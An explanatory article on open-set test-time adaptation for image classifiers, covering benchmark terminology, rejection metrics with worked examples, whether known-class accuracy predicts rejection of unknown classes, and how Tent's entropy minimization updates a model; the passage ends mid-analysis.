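# Open-set test-time adaptation: does better accuracy on known classes bring better rejection of unknown ones?

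## The open-set setting and how success in it is measured

Open-set test-time adaptation is a machine learning problem studied mostly in image classifiers. A classifier in use keeps updating itself on the unlabeled images it receives, so that it can cope with noise, blur or bad weather. Some of these images show things outside the classes it learned in training, and it should reject them.

*Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (Hu, Bian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driving system in fog. The system should still recognize familiar vehicles, but its camera also picks up a kind of obstacle that was absent from the training data. None of the system's classes fits the obstacle, so the best output is a refusal to classify it, which can then trigger a warning or hand the decision to a person. *Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the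 Wisdom of Crowds in Entropy Minimization* (Lee, Das and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a model that did not refuse. It was trained on street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, and it labeled guardrails and a garbage truck in another dataset, BDD-100K, as road.

Suppose adaptation helps the system name more of the vehicles correctly in fog. Adaptation could also make the system better at rejecting the obstacle, or it could make it worse. Whether rejection improves depends partly on how success is measured, and researchers measure it in at least half a dozen ways.

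### Known or unknown, shifted or not

Covariate shift changes how inputs look but not their true classes, as when fog obscures a car. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024), a survey of the field, describes it as a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x), between training and use, while p(y|x), the probability of each class given the input, stays the same. Semantic shift is the appearance of classes that are not among the training labels. Because either shift can occur without the other, *Unified Entropy Optimization for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (Gao, Zhang and Liu, 2024) divides the data a model may receive into four kinds.

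| | Usual appearance | Changed appearance |
|---|---|---|
| **Known class** | ID (in-distribution): a car on a clear day | csID, a shifted known input: a car in fog |
| **Unknown class** | OOD (out-of-distribution): a strange obstacle on a clear day | csOOD, a shifted unknown input: the same obstacle in fog |

The letters "cs" stand for "covariate-shifted". Open-set adaptation concerns the right-hand column. *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) defines its goal as classifying the csID inputs while rejecting the csOOD ones. Hu and colleagues also require that the unknown inputs not spoil the model's updates.

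### Two meanings of "out-of-distribution"

In papers on detection, as Gao and colleagues point out, the "out" in "out-of-distribution" means outside the set of classes, while in papers on generalization it means outside the usual range of appearances. A blurry photograph of a dog, to use an example from the detection benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), is therefore in-distribution for a detection researcher but typical out-of-distribution data for someone who studies robustness. Most detection work uses the class-based definition, according to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). Another survey, *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), applies the term whenever training and test distributions differ, which includes both kinds of shift. *On the Robustness of Open-World Test-Time Training* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) calls shifted inputs from known classes "weak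 OOD" and inputs from unknown classes "strong OOD".

Papers use "OOD accuracy" for two different metrics. In *The Best of Both Worlds* (2024), it is the share of shifted inputs from known classes that the model classifies correctly. In *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy* (Li and Shelhamer, 2026), it is the share of unknown inputs that the model rejects. A claim that a method "raised OOD accuracy" can therefore mean better classification of known classes or better rejection of unknown ones, and readers need to check the definition to tell which.

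Researchers also disagree about what a model should do with shifted inputs from known classes. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found no consensus among detection researchers on whether covariate shift should be a reason for rejection. They thought it should not, since the point of machine learning is to generalize beyond the training data. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) defends rejection for some shifts. Covariate shifts range from harmless corruptions to artefacts that make the task impossible, and it argues that in the latter case the input should be flagged and the prediction discarded. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) goes further and treats generalization and detection as fundamentally different goals, between which one must choose deliberately. It also objects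 that the features and outputs of an ordinary trained classifier are often poorly suited to detecting new classes, which matters for open-set adaptation because most of the field's rejection rules rely on them.

Researchers on open-set adaptation want a model to classify inputs from known classes correctly and reject inputs from unknown ones. They decide which inputs should be accepted by class alone, so a model should accept and classify a known object even in thick fog. This is reasonable in a benchmark, where the true class of every image is recorded. It is less clearly right on a road, where one might prefer a system that declines to name a vehicle it can barely see. The usual scores count that refusal as an error.

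### From closed-set to open-set adaptation

Xiao and Snoek date the rise of test-time adaptation (TTA) to around 2020. Two approaches to handling a new environment were already in use. Domain adaptation requires unlabeled images from the new environment during training, which is often unrealistic. Domain generalization trains the model for robustness on the original data and doesn't change it afterward, so the model learns nothing from the new environment. TTA starts from a model trained only on the original data (the source model) and adapts it during use, without labels or the training data.

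Test images arrive in batches. The model predicts a class for each image in a batch, then updates some of its parameters on that same batch, typically by making its own predictions more concentrated on a few classes. The updated model then handles the next batch. Only the predictions the model makes along the way count, and Gao and colleagues specify that later data may not influence an earlier prediction. Hu and colleagues output the predictions from before each update, so the source model handles the first batch alone and any benefit begins with the second. This order is not universal, and in Xiao and Snoek's general formula for updating a model's parameters, the update comes before the prediction. Practice also differs on whether to reset the model to its source state at each new kind of shift (episodic adaptation) or never to reset it (continual adaptation).

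Early TTA methods were closed-set, meaning they assumed that every test image belongs to one of the training classes. Work on domain adaptation had already dropped that assumption. Panareda Busto and Gall studied unknown categories in domain adaptation in 2017, but with the training data and the new data available together. In 2023 two groups brought the problem to TTA. Lee and colleagues, whose method is known as OSTTA, describe their paper as the first to address open-set test-time adaptation. Li and colleagues, whose method is called OWTTT, wrote that no existing method had considered the problem.

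The two groups built their unknown inputs differently. Lee and colleagues applied the same corruption to known and unknown images, so every image in a shot-noise batch has shot noise. Li and colleagues mixed corrupted known images with uncorrupted unknown inputs: random noise, handwritten digits from MNIST, house numbers from SVHN, and pictures from Tiny-ImageNet and CIFAR-100. (Their CIFAR-10 tables label the last of these CIFAR100-C, the name of the corrupted version, so that pair may be an exception.) If only the known images are corrupted, a detector could in principle separate the groups by image quality, without recognizing the classes. Gao and colleagues chose the OSTTA version, which corrupts both, because fog affects unknown objects as much as known ones, and because shifted unknown inputs are harder than clean ones to tell from shifted known inputs.

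The two groups also scored methods differently. Li and colleagues scored both classification and rejection. Lee and colleagues put unknown images into every batch but left them out of the main evaluation, which reports only the error on known classes. They were concerned that unknown images would make classification of the known classes worse, and they found a large effect. With unknown images in the stream, the error of Tent, a basic TTA method, on corrupted CIFAR-10 images rose from 12.56% to 27.80% after one pass. They examined the separation of known from unknown images in a side analysis, but their main results can't show whether better classification and better rejection go together. Three years later, Li and Shelhamer still described rejection as underexplored.

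### The standard test

Nearly all the evidence comes from pairs of image collections, one for the known classes and one for the unknown. CIFAR-10 is a set of small images in ten classes, including airplanes, cats, frogs and trucks, and CIFAR-10-C is the same set after artificial corruption. CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C are also corrupted sets, with a hundred and a thousand classes respectively. The fifteen standard corruptions, which include Gaussian noise, glass blur, snow and reduced contrast, each have five levels of severity. Gao and colleagues test at level 5, the most severe, as do Li and Shelhamer. The source model is trained only on clean images.

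For the unknown classes, researchers apply the same corruptions to another dataset. SVHN-C contains images of house numbers, and no digit is a CIFAR class. ImageNet-O-C contains objects that are outside the ImageNet classes but similar to them, such as garlic bread, which is similar to ImageNet's hot dogs. Textures-C contains patterns without objects, such as cracked mud or porous sponge. Gao and colleagues use CIFAR-100-C as known data with SVHN-C as the unknown data, while Li and Shelhamer use it as unknown data with CIFAR-10-C as the known data.

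Li and Shelhamer pair each known set with a near and a far unknown set. For CIFAR-10-C, the near set is CIFAR-100-C and the far set is SVHN-C. For ImageNet-C, they are ImageNet-O-C and Textures-C, respectively. Near unknowns look more like the known classes, so they should be harder to reject. Earlier results from Li and colleagues are consistent with this. An unadapted CIFAR-10 model with their detector attached rejected 99.97% of random-noise images but only 74.24% of CIFAR-100 images. A rejection rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which unknown set was used.

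In each batch, half the images belong to known classes and half to unknown ones. Li and Shelhamer's benchmark uses batches of 200 images for CIFAR-10-C and 64 for ImageNet-C. They reset the model between corruptions on CIFAR-10-C but let it run on through all fifteen on ImageNet-C, so their small-scale and large-scale results differ in resetting as well as scale. Gao and colleagues never reset the model, even on the CIFAR datasets, so the same method can get quite different numbers on the same images in the two papers. The even split is also a convention, and Li and Shelhamer call it unrealistic because the proportion of unknown objects on a real road would vary.

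### What the scores count

Every score is computed from a confidence value. For each image, the classifier produces a list of probabilities, one per known class, that sum to one. Confidence can be the largest of these probabilities, or it can be based on their entropy, H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. Entropy is low, and confidence therefore high, when one class has nearly all the probability. Entropy is high when the probability is spread evenly across the classes. The model accepts inputs whose confidence reaches a threshold and rejects the rest.

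In this example, a model receives eight inputs and the confidence threshold is 0.55. Four inputs belong to known classes and have confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The model predicts the right class for all of these except the one at 0.6. The other four inputs are unknown and have confidences of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

*Known-class accuracy* is the share of known inputs that the model accepts and classifies correctly. At the threshold of 0.55, the known inputs at 0.9 and 0.8 count as correct. The one at 0.6 is accepted but assigned the wrong class, and the one at 0.4 is assigned the right class but rejected, so the accuracy is 2 out of 4, or 50%. *Rejection accuracy* is the share of unknown inputs that the model rejects. The model accepts only the one at 0.7, so this accuracy is 75%. *Mixed accuracy* is the mean of the two, 62.5%. If the model accepts everything, known-class accuracy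 rises to 75%, rejection accuracy drops to 0%, and mixed accuracy is 37.5%. Li and colleagues prefer the harmonic mean, which is twice the product of the two accuracies divided by their sum. It is 60% at the threshold of 0.55 and zero when the model accepts everything, so it penalizes a gap between the two accuracies more heavily than mixed accuracy does.

The drop from 75% to 50% comes from the rejection threshold, not from a change in how well the model tells the known classes apart. Such drops are easy to misread in published tables. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, an unadapted model classified 70.6% of CIFAR-10-C correctly when it had to accept every image. With their rejection rule switched on and CIFAR-100 as the unknown data, the same model scored 52.7%. Known-class accuracies measured with and without rejection are therefore not comparable across papers. Li and Shelhamer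 report both kinds.

Mixed accuracy also builds in a value judgment by giving known and unknown inputs equal weight, however many there are of each. It matches the overall share of correct decisions only when half the inputs are unknown, as in the benchmark. It requires a threshold, and Li and Shelhamer pick the one that maximizes mixed accuracy. Choosing the threshold on the test corruptions would inflate the results, so they repeated the choice on four other corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) and got the same thresholds.

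Three other metrics don't require choosing a single operating threshold. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random known input has higher confidence than a random unknown one, with 50% being chance. The example has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs. The known inputs at 0.9 and 0.8 have higher confidence than all four unknown ones, the input at 0.6 is higher than three, and the input at 0.4 is higher than two, so the AUROC is 13/16, or 81.25%.

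*FPR95*, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, is the share of unknown inputs the model accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of the known ones. Lower is better. With only four known inputs, the model has to accept all of them to reach 95%, so the threshold falls to 0.4. The model then also accepts the unknown inputs at 0.7 and 0.5, which gives an FPR95 of 50%.

Three of the thirteen wins in the AUROC figure come from the known input at 0.6, which the model misclassified. AUROC measures only whether known inputs rank above unknown ones, so a confident mistake on a known class raises the score. The *open-set classification rate* (OSCR), which goes back to 2018 work by Dhamija and colleagues, counts only wins by correctly classified inputs. To compute it, one lowers the threshold step by step from the top, plots the share of known inputs that are both accepted and correctly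 classified against the share of unknown inputs accepted, and takes the area under the curve. The example scores 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 out of 16 pairs, or 62.5%. OSCR can never exceed AUROC or the accuracy the model reaches when it accepts everything.

Gao and colleagues use OSCR to measure the balance between classification and detection, which is sensible for ranking methods. But OSCR can mislead on the question about the vehicles and the obstacle. For example, adaptation might correct the mistake at 0.6 while pushing one unknown input from 0.5 up to 0.95, with everything else unchanged.

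| Score | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Known-class accuracy, accepting everything | 75% | 100% |
| Known-class accuracy at threshold 0.55 | 50% | 75% |
| Rejection accuracy at threshold 0.55 | 75% | 50% |
| Mixed accuracy at threshold 0.55 | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| AUROC | 81.25% | 62.5% |
| FPR95 (lower is better) | 50% | 50% |
| OSCR | 62.5% | 62.5% |

The model now classifies every known input correctly but is clearly worse at detecting unknown ones, yet mixed accuracy and OSCR are unchanged. FPR95 doesn't reflect the change either, because it is measured at a single point far down the ranking. The change is visible only when known-class accuracy is reported alongside AUROC or rejection accuracy. This example is artificial, but Li and Shelhamer found the same pattern on CIFAR-10-C with SVHN-C as the unknown data, where Tent raised known-class accuracy from 81.74% to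 85.26% while AUROC fell from 77.89% to 70.02%.

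## Why better classifiers were expected to reject unknown classes better

*Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) found that among classifiers trained in the usual way, with labels, those that made fewer mistakes on known classes were usually also better at picking out unknown ones. Tent's higher accuracy and lower AUROC on CIFAR-10-C contrast with this well-known result.

One could instead have expected better classifiers to reject unknown classes less well. A classifier might get better at telling cats from dogs by keeping only the features that separate the two, and a porcupine would then look to the classifier like one or the other.

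### The correlation between accuracy and rejection

The small benchmarks in this field split one dataset into known and unknown classes, or draw the unknown classes from a similar dataset. For example, a classifier learns six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and has to recognize images from the other four as unknown. Vaze and colleagues ran three training methods on several such benchmarks, from handwritten digits to TinyImageNet, where 20 classes are known and 180 unknown. The correlation between known-class accuracy and AUROC was 0.95. But this figure pools the datasets, and both measures are higher on digits than on TinyImageNet, so some of the correlation may come from differences in dataset difficulty rather than classifier quality.

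ImageNet is a better test, because every classifier is evaluated on the same images. Vaze and colleagues tested published classifiers from several architecture families on two sets of a thousand unknown classes, drawn from a larger version of ImageNet. The "Hard" set contains classes close to the known ones in ImageNet's class hierarchy, and the "Easy" set contains distant ones. The correlation between accuracy on known classes and rejection of unknown ones was 0.88 for the Hard set and 0.63 for the Easy set. Within one family, the ResNets, it was 0.99 for Hard and 1.00 for Easy. A vision transformer (a network built on attention instead of convolution) didn't follow the trend, but its pre-training had included classes from the unknown sets, so that result is hard to interpret.

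Rejection was expected to improve with every advance in ordinary image recognition, without separate work on it. Vaze and colleagues tested this on TinyImageNet with the same small network throughout. They trained it for longer, with more varied copies of the training images (augmentation) and with label smoothing, in which the training target leaves a little probability on the wrong classes. As a rejection score, they replaced the largest probability with the largest *logit*. Logits are the classifier's raw class scores, which softmax turns into probabilities. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so in a two-class problem logits of 9 and 7 give the same probabilities as 3 and 1, about 0.88 and 0.12, even though the largest logit is 9 in one case and 3 in the other.

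| Cumulative change | Known-class accuracy | AUROC | OSCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 passes through the data, largest probability as score | 64.3% | 68.9% | 51.4% |
| Largest logit as score | 64.3% | 69.6% | 50.7% |
| 200 passes, better learning-rate schedule | 77.7% | 74.8% | 64.3% |
| Stronger augmentation | 79.8% | 76.6% | 67.3% |
| 600 passes, with a gradual start | 82.5% | 78.4% | 70.3% |
| Label smoothing | 84.2% | 83.0% | 74.3% |
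| Five classifiers combined | 85.3% | 84.0% | 76.1% |

Earlier papers had reported an AUROC of 57.7% for the ordinary classifier on this benchmark, using networks trained for only 30 passes. With the longer training, and without combining classifiers, the ordinary classifier beat the best specialized methods on four of six benchmarks. One of those methods, ARPL+CS, also improved on most benchmarks with the same training, but its average AUROC then differed from the ordinary classifier's by only 0.03 points. Much of the apparent progress in rejection was probably progress in classification that nobody had reported separately.

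### The calibration argument

Vaze and colleagues explain the correlation through calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that it is right on 70% of the images it classifies with a confidence of 0.7. Formally, P(ŷ = y | f(x) = p) = p, where ŷ is the predicted class, y the true class and p the confidence. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. With unlimited data, a classifier that minimizes it is therefore perfectly calibrated. A classifier with a lower test error is presumably closer to this ideal, so it should also be better at rejecting unknown classes if low confidence is the criterion for rejection.

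The claim about cross-entropy is sound. Suppose that 70% of blurry images of a certain kind show a cat and 30% show a dog. A classifier that gives "cat" the probability q has an expected loss of −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q). The loss is lowest at q = 0.7, where it is 0.61, and rises to 1.39 at q = 0.99. It therefore favors the true probability, but only for images of the kind in the training data. That data contains no porcupines, so minimizing the loss doesn't determine how confident the classifier will be about them.

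The link from low error to good calibration is weaker. Vaze and colleagues present it as an assumption, and their own table gives some reason to doubt it. Label smoothing added only 1.7 points of accuracy but 4.6 points of AUROC, the largest AUROC gain relative to its accuracy gain. Yet a classifier that minimizes the smoothed loss doesn't output the true probabilities, because the target is no longer the true label. The property of proper scoring rules that the argument relies on therefore can't explain this gain.

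Calibration also differs from ranking, which AUROC measures. A classifier that is right on 80% of known images and gives every known image a confidence of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated on the known classes. If it also gives every unknown image 0.8, its AUROC is 50%. Halving every confidence ruins a good classifier's calibration but doesn't change its AUROC.

### Uncertain among known classes, or outside all of them

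The last step of the argument is to take uncertainty about which known class an image belongs to as a sign that it belongs to none of them. A classifier's probabilities sum to one over the known classes, so each is conditional on the image belonging to one of those classes, and they can't show how likely it is to belong to none.

*A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) gives the example of the Viceroy butterfly, a species that is not an ImageNet class but looks almost the same as the Monarch, which is. All 525 classifiers in the study labeled more than half of the Viceroy images as Monarchs. Monarch is the best answer among the known classes, so a classifier with accurate probabilities for those classes would choose it with high confidence. An image of a known class can also deserve low confidence.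 For example, a photograph may be too dark to show whether an animal is a husky or a wolf, even if both are known classes.

The overlap between the two kinds of doubt depends on the rejection score. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, measured this on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet. They computed AUROC separately for known images the network classified correctly and those it got wrong. Three of their 21 scores show the range: the largest probability, which uses only the network's output; KNN, which uses the distance to the nearest training images in feature space; and GRAM, which uses statistics of features from many layers.

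| Score | Correct known images against wrong ones | Correct known images against unknown | Wrong known images against unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest probability | 84.75% | 90.72% | 67.70% |
| KNN | 63.15% | 89.13% | 83.96% |
| GRAM | 50.03% | 89.67% | 89.66% |

The largest probability is a good indicator of the classifier's mistakes, so it often fails to distinguish misclassified known images from unknown ones. GRAM detects mistakes no better than chance, yet it separates unknown images about as well as the other scores do. A score can therefore recognize unknown classes without any information about whether the classifier is right, which the calibration argument gives no reason to expect.

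The correlation may also come from how overall AUROC is calculated. It is an average of the last two columns, weighted by the shares of correctly and wrongly classified known images. With the values for the largest probability, a classifier at 60% accuracy has an AUROC of 0.6 × 90.72 + 0.4 × 67.70 = 81.5%. At 80% accuracy it has 86.1%, even though it handles unknown images the same way and, at a fixed threshold, rejects no more of them.

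This is unlikely to be the whole explanation. On TinyImageNet, accuracy also rose by about 20 points before the classifiers were combined, and AUROC rose by 13.4 points with the largest logit as the score. Krumpl and colleagues also found a rank correlation of 0.87 across their 56 networks between AUROC for correctly classified images and AUROC for misclassified ones, so networks that handled one group well tended to handle the other well too.

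Vaze and colleagues offer another explanation that does not need calibration. The last layer of a classifier computes the logit of class j as wⱼ · Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the image's feature vector and wⱼ a weight vector for the class. The cross-entropy loss for an image of class c is

−w_c · Φ(x) + log Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · Φ(x)).

Training can lower the loss on clear images by making their feature vectors longer, which raises the logit of the right class. On ambiguous images, longer vectors also raise the logits of wrong classes, so training tends to keep those images' vectors short. Vaze and colleagues tracked feature lengths while training a network on six CIFAR-10 classes. At the start, known and unknown images had feature vectors of similar length. Later, the vectors of known images had grown much longer, while those of unknown images stayed shorter, like those of ambiguous images. Feature length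 alone worked well as a score for rejecting unknown images.

This fits the success of the largest logit better than calibration does, because the largest logit keeps information about length that softmax removes. But it is a tendency and can fail. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) found the same difference in length. They also trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with Mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels. Accuracy rose slightly, from 95.45% to 95.81%, but the average AUROC of the largest logit against six other datasets fell from 94.38% to 86.57%. They suggest that Mixup reduces the largest logits because it divides confidence between two classes. The harm depended on which unknown images were used, since Mixup did none on benchmarks with unknown classes from the same or similar datasets (90.32% without it,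 90.65% with it).

### Later tests on more classifiers

Galil and colleagues tested the correlation on a much larger scale, with 525 published ImageNet classifiers. For each classifier, they sorted thousands of unknown classes by the average confidence it gave them and built eleven test sets of increasing difficulty. The rank correlation between accuracy and average AUROC was 0.65 across all the classifiers, so accuracy was a fairly good guide to rejection. Among the most accurate fifth, however, the correlation was only 0.34 to 0.43. Correlations often shrink when the range of accuracies is narrow, but that can't fully explain the drop, because another correlation grew in the same fifth. How well a classifier's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones on known classes had a correlation with rejection of 0.4 to 0.5 among all classifiers and 0.54 to 0.77 among the most accurate.

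Vaze and colleagues themselves found the trend less clear at very high accuracies. They explained that either AUROC is also near its maximum at those accuracies or the relationship really does weaken.

Wang and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2021 paper, report that accuracy on known classes and rejection of unknown ones are positively related on small datasets and inversely related on large ones. The evidence for this is thin, and even their results on small data are mixed. Of three training methods on CIFAR-10, ordinary cross-entropy had the highest accuracy (95.45%) but the lowest average AUROC when the largest logit was used as the score (94.38%), while ARPL+CS had an accuracy of 91.02% and an AUROC of 95.05%.

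The study by Krumpl and colleagues is more informative because it kept the architecture and training data fixed and varied only the training method, using augmentation, self-supervised pre-training, modern training recipes, and adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network. Up to the accuracy of the standard ResNet-50 (76.19%), AUROC tended to rise with accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that accuracy the correlation was −0.082, and across all networks it was 0.04. Krumpl and colleagues describe this as a rise followed by a fall, but −0.082 is so close to zero that "a rise followed by no clear trend" would be about as accurate. The networks in the rising part are also mainly adversarially trained ones, which differ from the others in more than their lower accuracy.

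The results for individual scores differed widely from the average. At high accuracy, AUROC fell noticeably for SCALE and ReAct, which both adjust the network's activations, but hardly at all for GRAM. Krumpl and colleagues attribute the losses to strong regularization, such as Mixup, which compresses the feature space and narrows the range of the largest logits, making known and unknown images overlap more. The particular combination of network and score explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either did alone.

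The near-perfect correlation within the ResNet family and the near-zero one among versions of ResNet-50 can both be right. The ResNets in the first comparison differ in size, and a larger network may well have better features for both tasks. The versions of ResNet-50 differ only in training, and the latest techniques for raising accuracy don't all improve the features used for rejection. The TinyImageNet gains also came from training alone, but they started from a badly undertrained network, where Krumpl and colleagues would expect accuracy and rejection to rise together. Better training should therefore improve rejection in a weak classifier, but in a strong one the gain depends on the source of the extra accuracy and the choice of rejection score.

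### Accuracy on the line

None of these comparisons tests the situation in which test-time adaptation is used, where known and unknown images both have an unfamiliar appearance. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reports a correlation that covers part of this situation and is easy to confuse with the one Vaze and colleagues found. The paper uses no unknown classes and compares classifiers' accuracy on ordinary test images with their accuracy on the same known classes under covariate shift, which it calls out-of-distribution accuracy.

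They evaluated more than 3,000 models. On many shifts, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line after they used the probit function to stretch the accuracy scale near 0% and 100%. For CIFAR-10 classifiers, a straight line accounted for 99% of the variation on images with artificial fog (R² = 0.990) and 94% on images with changed brightness.

The linear trend did not hold on other shifts, notably Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C and the change of hospital in Camelyon17, where models must detect tumors in tissue images from a hospital absent from training. Models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one.

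Test-time adaptation fixes many of these failures. In *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023) applied seven adaptation methods to a wide range of networks. With Tent, R² on Camelyon17 rose from 0.33 to 0.97. The explanation uses a simple model with two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1, whose features follow a normal distribution with mean yμ and covariance Σ. A linear classifier with weights θ then has an accuracy of Φ(θᵀμ / √(θᵀΣθ)), where Φ is now the cumulative normal distribution. If a shift only rescales the mean by α and the covariance by γ², it multiplies the fraction inside Φ by α/γ for every classifier. The probit is the inverse of Φ, so when probit-scaled accuracy after the shift is plotted against probit-scaled accuracy before it, all classifiers lie on one line with slope α/γ.

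Kim and colleagues tested whether real features satisfy this condition after adaptation. They compared CIFAR-10 images with noisy versions in the layer before the output. Without adaptation, the average cosine similarity between the two sets of class means was 0.69, where 1 means the same direction. After Tent, it was 0.99, and the predicted slope of 0.753 was close to the observed 0.778. Adaptation had reduced a complicated change in the features to nearly a change of scale.

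A tighter line helps with accuracy on shifted known classes only by making it more predictable. Kim and colleagues found that the line persisted on some shifts even where adaptation lowered accuracy. They didn't measure rejection, which a change in feature scale could affect. If the last layer has no bias terms, halving a feature vector halves every logit, so the predicted class stays the same. A known image could then keep its correct label while its largest logit falls below the rejection threshold.

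### Rejection when known images also look different

*Full-spectrum* detection, a term from Yang and colleagues' 2022 paper, requires a detector to accept known classes in changed conditions as well as familiar ones. Most of the studies above use images of known classes only in familiar conditions, so they can't show whether an accurate classifier would also accept those classes when conditions change.

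Figures from Wang and colleagues suggest that a threshold that rejects most unknown classes would also reject many known objects that look unusual. They used the largest logit of an ImageNet classifier as the score. The AUROC for separating ordinary photographs of known classes from unknown classes was 80.28% on the easy set and 75.05% on the hard one. For art and other renditions of known classes it was 86.71%, so the score separated drawings of familiar objects from ordinary photographs more reliably than it separated entirely new objects. For corrupted photographs of known classes, it was 67.92%.

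*Towards Realistic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) applies a similar rule to detectors trained on a single class, counting corrupted images of that class as known. It concludes that existing benchmarks don't measure detection performance accurately. With only one known class, though, there is no classification accuracy to compare with rejection.

Wang and colleagues propose a metric, *outlier-aware accuracy*, for the tension between handling a shift and detecting it. It counts an accepted image as a success if the model classifies it correctly, and a rejected image as a success if the model would have misclassified it. Under this metric, unlike mixed accuracy, a model gets credit for rejecting an image of a vehicle barely visible in fog if it would have misclassified the vehicle.

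### Labels make the difference

The correlation that Vaze and colleagues found could still hold under covariate shift, but their explanations for it don't transfer to test-time adaptation. Vaze and colleagues compared classifiers that had each learned from labeled examples, whereas adaptation changes one such classifier without labels. A pattern among separately trained classifiers doesn't determine how accuracy and rejection change when one of them is adapted, so whether the two rise together across adaptation methods has to be measured separately.

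The first premise of the calibration argument fails for many adaptation methods, because they replace cross-entropy with the entropy of the model's own predictions, which is not a proper scoring rule. For the blurry images that show a cat 70% of the time, the expected cross-entropy and the entropy are both 0.61 when the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.7. If the model raises this to 0.99, the expected cross-entropy rises to 1.39, because the loss is large on the 30% of images that show dogs, while the entropy falls to 0.06. Entropy is computed without labels, so it does not penalize the errors on dogs, and minimizing it moves the model away from probabilities that were correct.

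## What entropy minimization does to known and unknown inputs

Tent is the simplest entropy-minimization method, and many open-set methods extend it. In *Tent*, Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) observed that on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, predictions with lower entropy were more often right, and stronger corruption came with higher entropy. They inferred that a model could learn from its own certainty when it has no labels. Their test images all belonged to known classes, so the observation doesn't cover confident predictions on images from unknown classes, such as house numbers.

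### How Tent updates a model

Tent changes only the normalization layers of a network. The network represents an image as a stack of channels, each recording how strongly some pattern appears. A batch normalization layer rescales each channel by computing x̄ = (x − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and then x′ = γx̄ + β, where the scale γ and the shift β were learned in training. The source model uses values of μ and σ estimated from the training images, which no longer match the channels' actual mean and standard deviation once fog or noise has changed them.

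For each batch of test images, Tent goes through four steps:

1. It replaces the stored μ and σ in every normalization layer with values computed from the batch.
2. It predicts a class for each image.
3. It computes the loss, which is the entropy of the predictions averaged over the batch.
4. It changes γ and β in every normalization layer by one gradient step that lowers this loss.

The new γ and β apply from the next batch on. They make up less than 1% of the network's parameters, and the rest, including the last layer, stay fixed. Wang and colleagues also tried updating all the parameters, but this never improved on the source model.

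With a single image, the loss has a trivial solution, which is to put all the probability on whichever class is already ahead. Tent relies on the batch to prevent this, since one set of γ and β has to serve every image in it. But a model that assigns every image to "frog" with certainty also has zero entropy, and adapting models do sometimes collapse in this way. Many later methods therefore subtract a second term from the loss:

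L = average of H(p) over the batch − λ H(p̄),

where p̄ is the average of all the predictions in the batch and λ a weight. H(p̄) is called the marginal entropy. If a two-class model predicts (1, 0) for both of two images, the average entropy is 0 and so is the marginal entropy. If it predicts (1, 0) and (0, 1), the average entropy is still 0, but the marginal entropy is log 2, about 0.69, so the loss is lower. Gao and colleagues include this term when they write down the usual loss for closed-set adaptation and cite Tent for it, but Tent's own loss is entropy alone.

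The marginal-entropy term also affects rejection. Gao and colleagues varied its weight, λ, in UniEnt, their extension of Tent, on CIFAR-100-C. Raising λ from 0.1 to 1.0 lowered known-class accuracy from 59.44% to 56.62% but raised AUROC from 87.02% to 94.53%. One possible reason is that the model assigns house numbers mostly to a few known classes, and the term lowers its confidence in classes it predicts often.

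On known classes alone, Tent works well. In the original experiments on CIFAR-10-C, the error was 40.8% without adaptation, 17.3% with new statistics only, and 14.3% with Tent. Most of the improvement came from the new statistics (step 1), which involve no learning. Entropy is also only loosely linked to correctness. Across 75 combinations of corruption and severity on CIFAR-100-C, the rank correlation between the change in entropy and the change in the true loss was only 0.22. Tent even raised the error of a model trained on handwritten digits from 71.3% to 79.8% when the model had to read house numbers.

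### The direction of the update

The formula for the gradient shows what the update does to an image from an unknown class. Let z_k be the logit of class k. Softmax has the derivative ∂p_j/∂z_k = p_j(1[j = k] − p_k), where 1[j = k] is 1 if j and k are the same class and 0 otherwise. Applying this to H = −Σⱼ p_j log p_j gives

∂H/∂z_k = −Σⱼ p_j(1[j = k] − p_k)(log p_j + 1) = −p_k(log p_k + H).

*Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the same derivation in full. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it changes each logit in proportion to p_k(log p_k + H).

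Suppose a model with the classes airplane, cat and truck gives an image the probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), which have an entropy of about 1.03. The pushes on the logits are 0.5 × (−0.69 + 1.03) ≈ +0.168 for airplane, −0.052 for cat and −0.116 for truck. If the logits moved by these amounts, the probabilities would become about (0.56, 0.27, 0.17).

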